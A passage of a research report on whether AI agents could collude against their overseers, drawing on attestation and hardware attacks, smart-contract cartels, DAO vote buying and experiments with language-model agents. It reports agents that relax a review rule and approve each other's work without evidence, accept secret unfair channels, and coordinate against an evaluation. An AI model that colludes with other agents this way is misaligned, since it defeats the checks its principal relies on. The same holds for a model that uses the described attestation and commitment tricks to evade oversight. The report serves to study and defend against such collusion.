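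A respectable certifier might refuse to certify that an agent always approves its partner's work. But Imamura's auditor is a program, and in principle such an auditor can certify any property that a computer can check, without anyone having to vouch for the agent. The colluders need an issuer that they both trust, even if the public doesn't. They also need access to the code or weights that the auditor has to examine. An agent that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it would need the model provider's help.

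### When the hardware can't be trusted

All these certificates depend on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which requires physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that such an attack on Intel's current secure hardware can reveal the signing key, which anyone can then use to forge reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

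Intel and AMD both treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their protections, Intel in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD plans no fix. A real remedy would require changes to the processors, and Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for them.

Some older hardware is vulnerable even without physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the company's current protection. An attacker with this secret can forge valid reports for any version of the processor's firmware, including versions that fix known flaws.

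Forged reports would undermine a collusive agreement as much as an honest one. If A's operator keeps the machine in its own building, A could appear to run the agreed program while running another. B would then have to rely on watching what A does, as it would without the reports. Rival firms that distrust each other would have little reason to accept reports from each other's machines.

A and B could agree to use machines that neither can physically access. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the hardware that issues certificates. Ordinary attestation doesn't show who manages a machine, so Sakurai proposes an additional certificate in which an organization vouches for the unique number of each processor it manages. Checking this certificate takes about 5 milliseconds. AMD already offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, and Intel has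 proposed certificates signed by a machine's owner. Sakurai's version works with processors from several makers, and any organization can issue it, including a blockchain community. B could use such a certificate to insist that A's program run in a large cloud provider's data center, but B would then have to trust the provider.

### The price of corrupting the hosts

Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEEBFT*, estimate when the hosts themselves would find it profitable to break in. They assume that physical access is enough to extract any secret, so the hosts' fear of getting caught is the only protection. In their model, a system divides its secrets among *n* providers, and any *K* of them can recover the secrets by working together. These *K* providers share a prize ω if nobody catches them. With *p* as the chance that someone does and *F* as what each would then lose, breaking in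 pays if

(1 − *p*)ω/*K* ≥ *pF*.

In the main example, three of five providers have to collude, *p* is 15% and *F* is $135 billion. The prize would have to be at least 3 × (0.15/0.85) × $135 billion, or about $71 billion. Shamis and colleagues assume that the providers could extract only 6% of the system's total value before others reacted. The system could therefore safely hold up to about $1.19 trillion.

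That figure depends on some generous assumptions. The $135 billion is 7.5% of the market value of a $1.8 trillion company, a percentage based on how far share prices fall after data breaches. The 15% comes from an estimate of how likely a price-fixing cartel is to get caught in a year, which may have little to do with break-ins at data centers. If *p* were 5%, the safe total would fall to about $355 billion. It would also fall, to about $88 million, if each host stood to lose only $10 million.

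Even when the prize is large enough, it remains an equilibrium for no provider to join. A provider that tries to recruit others risks exposure and gains nothing if they refuse. The providers therefore face the same problem of shared expectations as A and B do without a deposit.

A deal between two agents would rarely involve enough money to tempt a large cloud provider. Reputable hosts would therefore protect colluding agents from each other, just as they protect honest customers. A small operator that hosts its own agent is a greater risk to the other agent in the deal. With *K* = 1, the formula implies that the operator would cheat if the prize exceeded about 18% of what it would lose if caught.

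### Who controls the certificates

In the code-review example, the company can control everything A and B would need. It can issue their credentials, hold the keys, read the reports and decide which fingerprints to allow. Attestation then helps the company, because an unknown fingerprint shows that someone has changed a reviewer.

This control doesn't extend to how an approved model behaves. Two agents can have valid credentials, run approved code and still approve each other's work without reading it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a system in which a monitor outside the language model enforces the rules, but lists collusion among authorized agents as an unsolved problem. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists agent collusion among seven categories of threats that arise when agents use blockchains.

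Honest certificates might even help A and B collude. If a certificate identifies the model that A runs, B may learn that A is a copy of itself and expect A to make the same decision. A company could avoid this by keeping the certificates to itself, since A and B don't need to see each other's certificates to review code.

Nobody has this control over rival firms, which don't need approval from their customers or a regulator for the code their agents run. A regulator with access to the reports would see only fingerprints of the programs, unless it could also demand the programs themselves.

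Agents might also obtain these things without their principal. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that hold their own keys and money and that no operator can shut down. They cite one study in which models copied themselves on the same machine, and another in which models failed to complete the whole process on outside servers, where identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that agents will have a harder time getting certificates elsewhere if hosting and payment companies check their customers' identities.

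### Which cartel tasks the technologies cover

Certificates could help colluders even before they reach a deal. Firms that want to agree on a price may hesitate to reveal their costs, because a rival could use the figures if the talks fail. *Conditional Recall* shows how secure hardware could let agents commit to forgetting what they learned in talks that end without a deal. Its examples are sales of information and bargaining, but price talks between rivals involve the same risk.

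The table compares the technologies with the tasks a cartel has to manage, assuming the hardware is secure and the agents can get the certificates and money they need.

| Task | Identity credential | Attested code | Audit tied to the code's fingerprint | Smart contract with deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms | No | Partly: can protect secrets during talks | No | Partly: binds both at once, but someone has to propose the terms |
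| Noticing cheating | Partly: shows who acted | Yes, for actions that the attested program controls | Partly: gives evidence in advance of how the code behaves | No: needs a reliable source of facts |
| Punishing cheating | Partly: makes it harder to return under a new name | Partly: the program can refuse partners whose reports fail | No | Yes, up to the size of the deposit |
| Withstanding competition from outsiders | No | No | No | No |
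| Withstanding the authorities | No: leaves a record of who took part | Partly: hides the program's contents but not that it runs | Partly: keeps the code secret but discloses the result | No: a public ledger shows that the contract exists |

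## Have smart contracts made collusion easier where they are already used?

People have used smart contracts to hold and move money since the mid-2010s, so if these contracts make collusion easier, the effect may already be visible in the markets and organizations that use them. Economists and lawyers predicted in the late 2010s that blockchains would help cartels. So far, there is better evidence that smart contracts help people buy votes than that they help firms fix prices.

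### What a shared ledger tells sellers

*Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017; published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2019) builds on Green and Porter's model of cartels whose members can't tell cheating from weak demand. In the paper's model, two established sellers offer a similar service, such as international payments. In each round, customers turn up with probability λ. Each seller sees its own customers, but not its rival's customers or prices.

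To collude, the sellers charge as much as customers will pay and split the customers between them. A seller that gets no customers in a round doesn't know whether nobody came or its rival undercut it. The sellers therefore have to start a price war after every such round, even if neither cheated.

A blockchain gives colluding sellers more information because the participants whose computers confirm transactions are often also its users. A seller that helps confirm a transaction learns that customers came, even if encryption hides the details. If the seller had no customers itself, it can infer that its rival took them all. The sellers therefore need to start a price war only when one of them has actually cheated.

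Suppose the two sellers are equally good, a seller that serves the whole market earns 1, each earns half of that when they collude, and neither earns anything in a price war. If cheating leads to a permanent price war, Cong and He's conditions for collusion simplify to

δ ≥ 1/(2λ) without the blockchain, and δ ≥ 1/(1 + λ) with it.

If customers come in 60% of rounds, the sellers can collude without the blockchain only if their discount factor δ is at least 0.83, but with it 0.63 is enough. If customers come in half of the rounds or fewer, the sellers can't collude without the blockchain, however patient they are.

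The blockchain also makes collusion more profitable for patient sellers. If δ is 0.9 and customers come in 60% of rounds, sellers without a blockchain need price wars of at least eight rounds to deter cheating, and collusion is worth 0.98 to each of them. With the blockchain, they never have to fight a price war, and collusion is worth 3.

This is tacit collusion, because the sellers only watch each other. Cong and He also describe an explicit version, in which the sellers sign a smart contract. If one of them serves all the customers, the contract transfers that seller's entire profit to the other. Cheating then earns nothing, so even very impatient sellers can collude. Cong and He give this version less attention because they expect it to be easy to detect and illegal under competition law.

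Smart contracts can also help customers by letting new sellers enter the market. In the model, ordinary contracts can't make payment depend on delivery, so customers avoid unknown sellers, who might take their money and deliver nothing. With a smart contract, a new seller can accept payment only on delivery and pay a small penalty if it fails to deliver. A fraudulent seller would lose money on this offer, so customers can trust an unknown seller that makes it.

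The newcomer pushes prices down unless it joins the cartel, and all three sellers can collude if they are patient enough. In the outcome that is best for the sellers, customers are worse off than they could ever be without the blockchain. In a 2018 version of the paper, Cong and He conclude that blockchains allow a wider range of outcomes, not that they always raise prices.

O'Connor and Wilson (2019), in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, found that when firms can predict demand better, collusion may become possible where it wasn't before, but it may also break down where it used to work. For example, a firm that knows demand is unusually high has more to gain by undercutting its rivals. Cong and He's model leaves out this temptation because the same number of customers come whenever any come.

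### Keeping sellers away from the records

Cong and He suggest separating the people who keep a blockchain's records from the people who use it. Sellers could still sign smart contracts with their customers, but they would no longer help confirm other sellers' transactions.

Partly separating sellers from record-keeping would achieve little. Suppose a seller has a 1% chance of helping to confirm any given transaction. Over 500 transactions, the chance that it hears of none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Using fewer record-keepers isn't a good solution either, because each would have more influence over the record and so more reason to falsify it.

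Cong and He acknowledge that firms in the same industry may be the best qualified to confirm a transaction. Separating sellers from record-keeping also requires that only the parties to a transaction can see it, because sellers can read a public blockchain's ledger without helping to keep it.

They also propose giving regulators direct access to the blockchain, so regulators can see what the colluding sellers see. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, thinks such measures would either fail or remove the features that make blockchains useful.

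### How a cartel might use a blockchain

Schrepel, a competition lawyer, follows an imagined cartel from start to finish. Firms that fix prices usually can't enforce their agreement in court, but smart contracts carry out an agreement whether or not it is legal. Schrepel argues that this turns collusion from a non-cooperative game into a cooperative one, in which players can make binding agreements.

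Smart contracts help members of an operating cartel monitor each other while hiding more of their conduct from outsiders. In one of Schrepel's examples, four companies each pay ten tokens into a smart contract, which redistributes them according to how well each company keeps the agreement. A company that cheats has to pay in more. This punishes only the cheater, whereas a price war would hurt all four. Outsiders see at most some payments between pseudonyms, and a private blockchain can hide even those.

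Smart contracts could also end the cartel. One might expel a company that sells 20% below the agreed price for more than a week. Another might let a company leave if a partner's sales rise by more than 30%, and a third might delete the records from a private blockchain.

Schrepel expects fewer firms to apply for leniency, because cartel members would trust each other more and might lack the evidence that the authorities require. A decline could matter a great deal, since leniency applications reveal up to 80% of the European Union's cartel cases. But he expects automatic punishments and exits to make cartels collapse more suddenly. Overall, he predicts that cartels will be more numerous and more profitable, but not necessarily longer-lasting.

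In a later talk for the Network Law Review, Schrepel points out that a sudden collapse makes it harder for the cartel's victims to sue, because without an official decision against the cartel, they have to prove the collusion themselves.

The talk also describes some limits. A program can't easily adapt when the market changes. If members adjust the terms by hand, they have to trust each other again. Most cartels would also need an oracle to supply outside data, and a member that controlled it could manipulate the data. Combining several oracles reduces this risk but makes the system more complicated.

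Some of the advantages Schrepel lists are also hard to combine. A public blockchain gives members a record that nobody can easily alter, but it remains available as evidence. On a private blockchain the evidence can be deleted, but the owner could also rewrite the record to cheat the other members. Neither type reveals a secret discount that a firm gives outside the blockchain, so Stigler's problem remains. Schrepel acknowledges that companies such as Chainalysis already help the police identify users from patterns in their payments, and he describes a race between these companies and blockchain developers.

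It is also unclear how many cartels such contracts would keep from collapsing. Schrepel cites the same 2006 survey by Levenstein and Suslow for two different claims, that about half of cartels end because of internal conflict and that only 12% end by themselves. The lower figure is closer to Levenstein and Suslow's later study, in which six of 81 convicted cartels ended mainly because of cheating.

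### When a program counts as an agreement

Competition law in the United States mainly prohibits agreements, not high prices. Dorner (2021) explains in *Algorithmic collusion* that firms may legally charge the same high price if each decides independently, even if each expects the others to do the same. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, gave a practical reason for this in 1988: a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets its prices.

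According to the Supreme Court, an agreement requires "a conscious commitment to a common scheme." It doesn't have to be a written document. Two rivals that sign a smart contract to keep prices high have probably made such a commitment, and the code may be good evidence of it.

European law also covers "concerted practices," in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Schrepel notes that a European court has said a firm may be taking part in one even if it discloses market information on its own initiative. Posting prices on a shared blockchain could therefore be legally risky in Europe even if no firm promises anything in return.

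Antitrust law is much better suited to stopping Cong and He's explicit contract than their tacit version, in which sellers only watch the ledger. In *Antitrust Enforcement Needs an Upgrade to Combat Digital Tacit Collusion*, the law firm Constantine Cannon explains that American courts require "plus factors," further evidence of an agreement, before they treat parallel prices as a conspiracy. The firm worries that smart contracts could automate the signals that rivals send each other through their prices. Programs that read each other's code might be easier to challenge, because a company whose program keeps prices high only when a rival has installed a matching program would have trouble arguing that it acted independently.

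Competition law would do little for the company in the code-review example, because A and B aren't rival firms.

The cartels Schrepel describes are hypothetical. In a follow-up article, *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, he wrote that the frequency of blockchain-based agreements was "yet to be quantified." He dismisses collusion by pricing algorithms in the same article, partly because nobody has shown how common it is. He still thinks blockchains deserve more attention, because he expects current law to be mostly ineffective once such agreements appear.

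Counting prosecutions would not settle how common these cartels are, because authorities detect only 10% to 33% of cartels, according to estimates Schrepel cites. If they had a 20% chance of catching each cartel that uses smart contracts, the chance that all of them escaped would be 51% for three cartels and 0.1% for 30. A complete absence of cases would therefore be evidence against widespread use, but a few cartels could easily go undetected. That evidence would be much weaker if blockchains hide cartels as well as Schrepel fears. If the chance of detection were only 2%, all 30 cartels would escape 55% of the time.

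### Votes for sale

Smart contracts already help people buy votes in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO uses smart contracts to hold its money and carry out its members' decisions. Members usually have one vote for each token they own and can delegate their votes. A vote sale resembles a side contract because the buyer and seller both gain, while the other members have to accept the result.

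In 2024, *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* called vote buying a plausible future concern, but also described Paladin Lending, a protocol built for that purpose. Token holders deposit their tokens in a pool and earn fees from people who pay to use the votes. Because the buyers don't own the tokens, they lose nothing if the vote harms the DAO and the tokens fall in value.

A prominent case followed in April 2025 at the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a user called hitmonlee.eth paid LobbyFi 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes attached to 19.3 million tokens. LobbyFi lets token holders earn money from votes they don't use. The tokens were worth over $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the tokens' value. The buyer ended up with more votes than some of the DAO's established delegates.

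The buyer used the votes to support Joseph Schiarizzi's candidacy for an oversight committee. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), the purchase helped him win a seat that paid 66 ether, about 13 times the price of the votes. But Schiarizzi wrote in *Thank you for making this distinction and waiting until after the election*, a post on Arbitrum's forum, that he had voluntarily disclosed the bought votes and that doing so had hurt his candidacy.

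In the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, a group called blockful bought votes through LobbyFi to test the DAO's defenses. A commenter in *Governance Security*, the forum thread about the test, put the price at 1.4 ether.

Members disagreed about what to do. In *DAO Discussion*, another thread on the forum, some proposed making buyers divide their votes among several candidates, and another post proposed a cap on bought votes. Several members opposed a ban. They thought it was a larger problem that LobbyFi was the DAO's biggest delegate, with nearly 20 million votes, and they wanted other delegates to become more active.

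The Arbitrum case shows that a side deal can cost little when strangers don't have to trust each other. But the price was probably low partly because many token holders don't vote, so they give up nothing by selling their votes. People also buy votes without smart contracts, as researchers have documented among shareholders of ordinary companies. We can't tell from this case how much of the vote buying would have happened without smart contracts.

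Votes are also unusually easy to trade by smart contract, because the vote and the payment can both take place on a blockchain. The contract can therefore check that the seller has delivered the vote without relying on outside data, which most price cartels would need.

The buyer at Arbitrum also had little need to hide, whereas A and B would lose their deal if the company found out about it. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites Votium as an active marketplace where smart contracts carry out and verify vote buying, and adds that confidential vote buying is technically possible in principle. Some voting systems try to prevent such deals by making it impossible for voters to prove how they voted.

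Not all payments for votes are collusion. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* covers Hidden Hand, a marketplace for systems such as Curve and Convex, where members vote on which projects receive newly issued tokens. Projects use it to pay members who vote for them. If members accept these payments as part of the system, they don't defeat the system's purpose.

### Deals with the people who run the blockchain

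A block producer, called a miner on some blockchains, decides which transactions go into the next block and in what order. Other users rely on it to follow the rules, so it can profit from side deals, much as the supervisor in Tirole's model can.

*Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) gives a theoretical example. Suppose a blockchain charges a fixed fee of 10 for each transaction, all of which goes to the miner. A user whose transaction is worth only 6 would normally not submit it. The miner could invite the user to pay the 10 and secretly refund 7. The user then pays 3 for something worth 6, the miner earns an extra 3, and the official fee no longer determines what the user really pays.

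However, the miner doesn't know what the transaction is worth to the user. A user who would have paid the full 10 could claim that it was worth only 6 and pay 3. The miner would then lose 7 by offering the deal. A smart contract that guarantees the refund doesn't prevent this lie. Colluders who keep secrets from each other may therefore fail to agree on terms even if they can enforce any agreement they reach.

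### From blockchains to AI agents

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) apply this experience to AI. Several of them work for the Ethereum Foundation or for Flashbots, a company that studies how block producers profit from their position. They argue that research on cooperation between AI systems often assumes that reliable commitments are available. On blockchains, people and trading programs already use commitment devices with large sums at stake, and the people who run the devices have their own interests.

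For example, a block producer can see a transaction before it takes effect and simulate the result. If a trader is about to buy enough to raise the price, the block producer can buy just before the trader and sell just after. Sun and colleagues expect similar behavior wherever AI agents coordinate through a mediator that sees their plans.

Agents might also bribe the mediator. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two cars at an intersection follow a mediator's random signal, and each scores 4.3 points on average. If one car bribes the mediator to always let it drive fast while the other stops, it scores 7 and the other scores 2. Since the signal is supposed to be random, the losing car can't easily prove anything is wrong. Sun and colleagues estimate that the mediator could earn about 2 points a round from such bribes.

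Colluding agents face the same danger. If A and B keep their deposits on a blockchain and A cheats, A might pay a block producer to hold back B's claim until the deadline passes. But a corrupt block producer could also help colluders, for instance by delaying an informer's report in Dong and colleagues' scheme.

There are two main ways to make sure participants keep their commitments. The first is to use cryptographic proofs to show that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 these made even a small language model such as GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Most systems therefore relied on the second, which is to catch and penalize cheats. Penalties work badly when cheating occasionally brings an enormous gain. Sun and colleagues cite an incident from April 2023 in which someone exploited such a mismatch between penalty and gain, causing a loss of $20 million.

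A deposit between colluding agents would have the same weakness if the gain from cheating varied. If some of A and B's reviews mattered more than others, the deposit would have to be large enough to deter cheating on the most tempting one, and the agents would have to know in advance how large the gain from cheating could be.

Sun and colleagues still see decentralized commitment devices as a promising way to make cooperation between AI agents more secure. They worry mainly about agents and mediators that exploit other participants, and less about agents that use the devices to keep a pact against their overseer. They want researchers to run AI agents on real blockchains, where they would face actual opponents and financial incentives.

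## Do today's AI agents collude, and do they need binding commitments to do it?

Researchers have seen AI agents collude in simulated markets, in simulated workplaces and in tests where agents check each other's work. The agents in these experiments had no deposits, smart contracts or other ways to bind each other. In the clearest cases they didn't need any, because neither partner stood to gain by cheating the other. In other experiments, agents have a reason to cheat and enforceable contracts make a large difference, but there is no overseer to collude against.

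### Pricing agents

Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error can charge more than the competitive price without exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found the same for agents built on language models. Harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how much the agents colluded.

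Cahyono summarizes several follow-up studies. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as firms that sold several products divided the market among themselves without being told to. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that collusion survived when the models differed in size, but not when a language model faced a program that learned by trial and error. Adding sellers generally weakened the collusion.

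These agents can't make binding agreements, so if they do hold each other to high prices, they have to do it by threatening a price war.

High prices alone don't show that AI agents are threatening to punish undercutting. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that two agents form a cartel only if each would respond to undercutting with price cuts that make it unprofitable. Two agents that misread their market could charge equally high prices, and an overseer would need a different remedy for them.

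A small pilot by Cahyono shows how easily collusion can be confused with poor pricing. Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna set prices in five simulated markets, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. In three markets, both firms settled near the monopoly price. In the other two, they stayed above it, which costs both firms profit. When Cahyono replaced one firm's agent in each of the first three markets, both firms were near the monopoly price in only 9 of 30 periods, compared with all 30 when no agent was replaced. But the new agents pushed prices up, because they started near the highest price allowed. These agents may not have known what to charge.

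### Agents that plan to collude and then don't

Nakamura and colleagues tested agents that work for a single principal. In one of their simulated workplaces, a team of agents divides up software tickets that suit some agents better than others. For each of 19 models, the researchers gave two of the agents a private channel and compared the results with runs of the same tasks without it.

They measured collusion in two ways. A language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. For the actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have had, given what the others did, minus the reward it got. The coalition's advantage is then

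average regret of the other agents − average regret of the two colluders.

The private channel changed what the agents wrote more than what they did. When the agents had no instruction to collude, the average score for their messages rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, and if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. A longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, found a gain, but the researchers had picked that model because its first results looked strong.

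When the researchers told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Even then, some pairs agreed on a plan in writing but took actions that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper."

The reason seems to be poor planning rather than betrayal. Colluding agents running on the model Kimi-K2 gained little from choosing their tickets first, although better tickets were available. Some pairs tried to influence the rest of the team by claiming authority or offering favors, but this sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same ticket. A binding contract could have assigned each colluder a ticket, but the pair would still have had to work out a good assignment.

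Colluders did better when one of them controlled something the others needed. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often didn't.

### Accepting an offer to collude

Many agents accept a private channel when offered one, though they may not think of setting one up themselves. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret advantage, either a private channel or a strategic hint. The agents were playing one of two four-player games, a bluffing card game or an apple-harvesting game set beside a shared river. They were told the advantage was unfair to the other players, and it took effect only if a partner also agreed.

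Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but their refusals depended heavily on the wording. When a new description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time.

Models willing to collude sometimes couldn't find a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but usually chose Claude as its partner for the hint, and Claude refused, so only 3% of those alliances took effect. In games between four small open-weight models, the alliances that formed coordinated against the other players and opened a lasting gap in scores, though only the partners' initial consent held them together. The victims were rival players, so these games don't show whether the same models would accept an offer to deceive their principal.

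Agents can also work together without such an offer. Luo and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated against the evaluation without human direction.

### Ten rounds of checking each other's work

The closest match to agents A and B is the game with undeliverable work logs that Luo and colleagues and Cahyono both used. It comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents play up to about ten episodes. In each, both do a task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug, and then exchange messages about their work. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work, learns whether its verdict was right, and writes a private note. Both remember all earlier episodes.

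In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages hold only about 1,000 characters in total. An agent that follows the rule against accepting work without its complete log therefore has to reject the work every time. Because the work is correct in 87% of cases, the agent is repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

Neither agent accepts in the first episode. After a few rejections, one of them typically writes a note that relaxes the rule, for example by treating a summary as good enough, and then accepts. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted without the log. When an agent was still rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note and 11% of the time after other notes.

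Shi and colleagues found that both agents accepted at least once in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The table gives the share of episodes in which both accepted, based on ten runs of ten episodes for each model.

| Model | Both accepted without the log |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% |
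| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% |

Stronger models were no safer. Claude Opus 4.6 did its own tasks best and was among the models that colluded most.

The game makes collusion easy because nobody can both follow the rule and accept good work. Some of the agents' behavior is a sensible response to a bad rule, but it would still have harmed a principal that relied on the checks. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, it approved faulty work in about one verdict in ten.

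### What kept the agents colluding

Cahyono tested what sustains this kind of collusion. For each of three models, he saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time, then restarted each one with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards continue) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
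| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and a fresh agent replaces one of the two | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewards started the collusion, since pairs that never received any never colluded. But rewards don't explain why it continued. With the penalty, an agent that accepted could earn at most 10 − 10 = 0 points for its verdict, while rejecting never earned less than 0. Yet most pairs kept accepting for the four episodes of the test.

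Memory better explains why the collusion continued after the rewards stopped. In a smaller test, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding at once if it could remember only the last two episodes. When it could remember five, it stopped gradually as the rewarded episodes dropped out of its memory. Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, it colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the rewards had stopped.

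The agents didn't need shared training to collude. Cahyono also replaced one colluder with a fresh agent running on a different model while the rewards continued. The new pair colluded within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh.

The agents showed little sign of returning favors. After the rewards stopped and one agent was replaced, the newcomer rejected the remaining colluder's work every time, but the colluder still accepted the newcomer's work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. An agent that accepted work only in return for acceptance would have stopped doing so.

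An exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna points to the same conclusion. Agents with a history of collusion accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents with no history. An auditor then asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", but no agent lied to protect its partner. In a separate test, one agent admitted that its work might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asked for the same in return. The partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

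When no messages could get through, the colluders accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts. They had come to treat a summary as enough evidence, but they had not agreed to approve everything. When Cahyono made room for complete logs and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases across the three models.

Pairs made an explicit agreement in 9 of the 45 histories. After the rewards stopped without notice, these pairs kept accepting in every episode, but so did pairs of the same models that had never discussed one. Promising made no visible difference, as expected in a game where neither agent gains by breaking the deal.

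### Training one agent to refuse

If the agents have learned a bad habit, better training might remove it. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depend on the evidence behind each verdict:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better, however likely the work is to be correct. Penalizing only the approval of faulty work is less reliable. If a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and approving faulty work costs an extra λ, then accepting blindly still pays when the chance *p* that the work is correct satisfies

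*p* > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

As agents get better at their work, an overseer needs a larger extra penalty to deter blind acceptance. The penalty must exceed 11 points when *p* is 0.87 and 36 points when *p* is 0.95.

After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65%. They did their own tasks about as well as before, and they still accepted 92% of the time when the log arrived. The training still worked when the researchers reworded the rule.

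One trained agent was enough to prevent most of the collusion. Paired with an untrained agent, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%. The trained agents still faced pressure to accept when they were told they were wrong, but nobody offered them a bribe or a contract. The results don't show whether such an agent would turn down a deal that paid it to approve unread work.

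### What happens when agents can gain by cheating

Agents often break ordinary promises when they benefit from doing so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks, with nothing to enforce it. Agents whose partners kept to the contract broke it in 16% to 90% of runs, even when it was easy to keep. Instructions not to break it, or incentives of the kind institutions provide, cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Agents with a history of broken promises would make poor partners for a collusive deal unless something enforced it.

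Researchers tried enforceable contracts with agents that learn by trial and error before trying them with language models. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), such agents could agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on what happened in the game. The researchers proved that if the agents can choose from enough different contracts and everyone can observe everything, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the best total result. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point in the game onwards.) They also developed a training method that led agents to good joint results in experiments.

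In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a board game. Two players cross a grid by handing in colored chips, and each may need colors that only the other has. A player can promise to supply the chips for the other's later steps. Without a contract, players failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

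The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. A language model turned the agreed terms into a list, which software carried out by moving the chips automatically. A player that lacked the chips it owed scored zero. The players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts left in ordinary language did worse. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with an automatic one and 46% with one in ordinary language, even though the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed and accepted fewer additional trades, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade.

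### Contracts, repetition and reputation compared

The most useful comparison for collusion comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested six language models on four games in which players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted not to. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same ranking of payoffs as the game between A and B. The researchers tried several ways to support cooperation:

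- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
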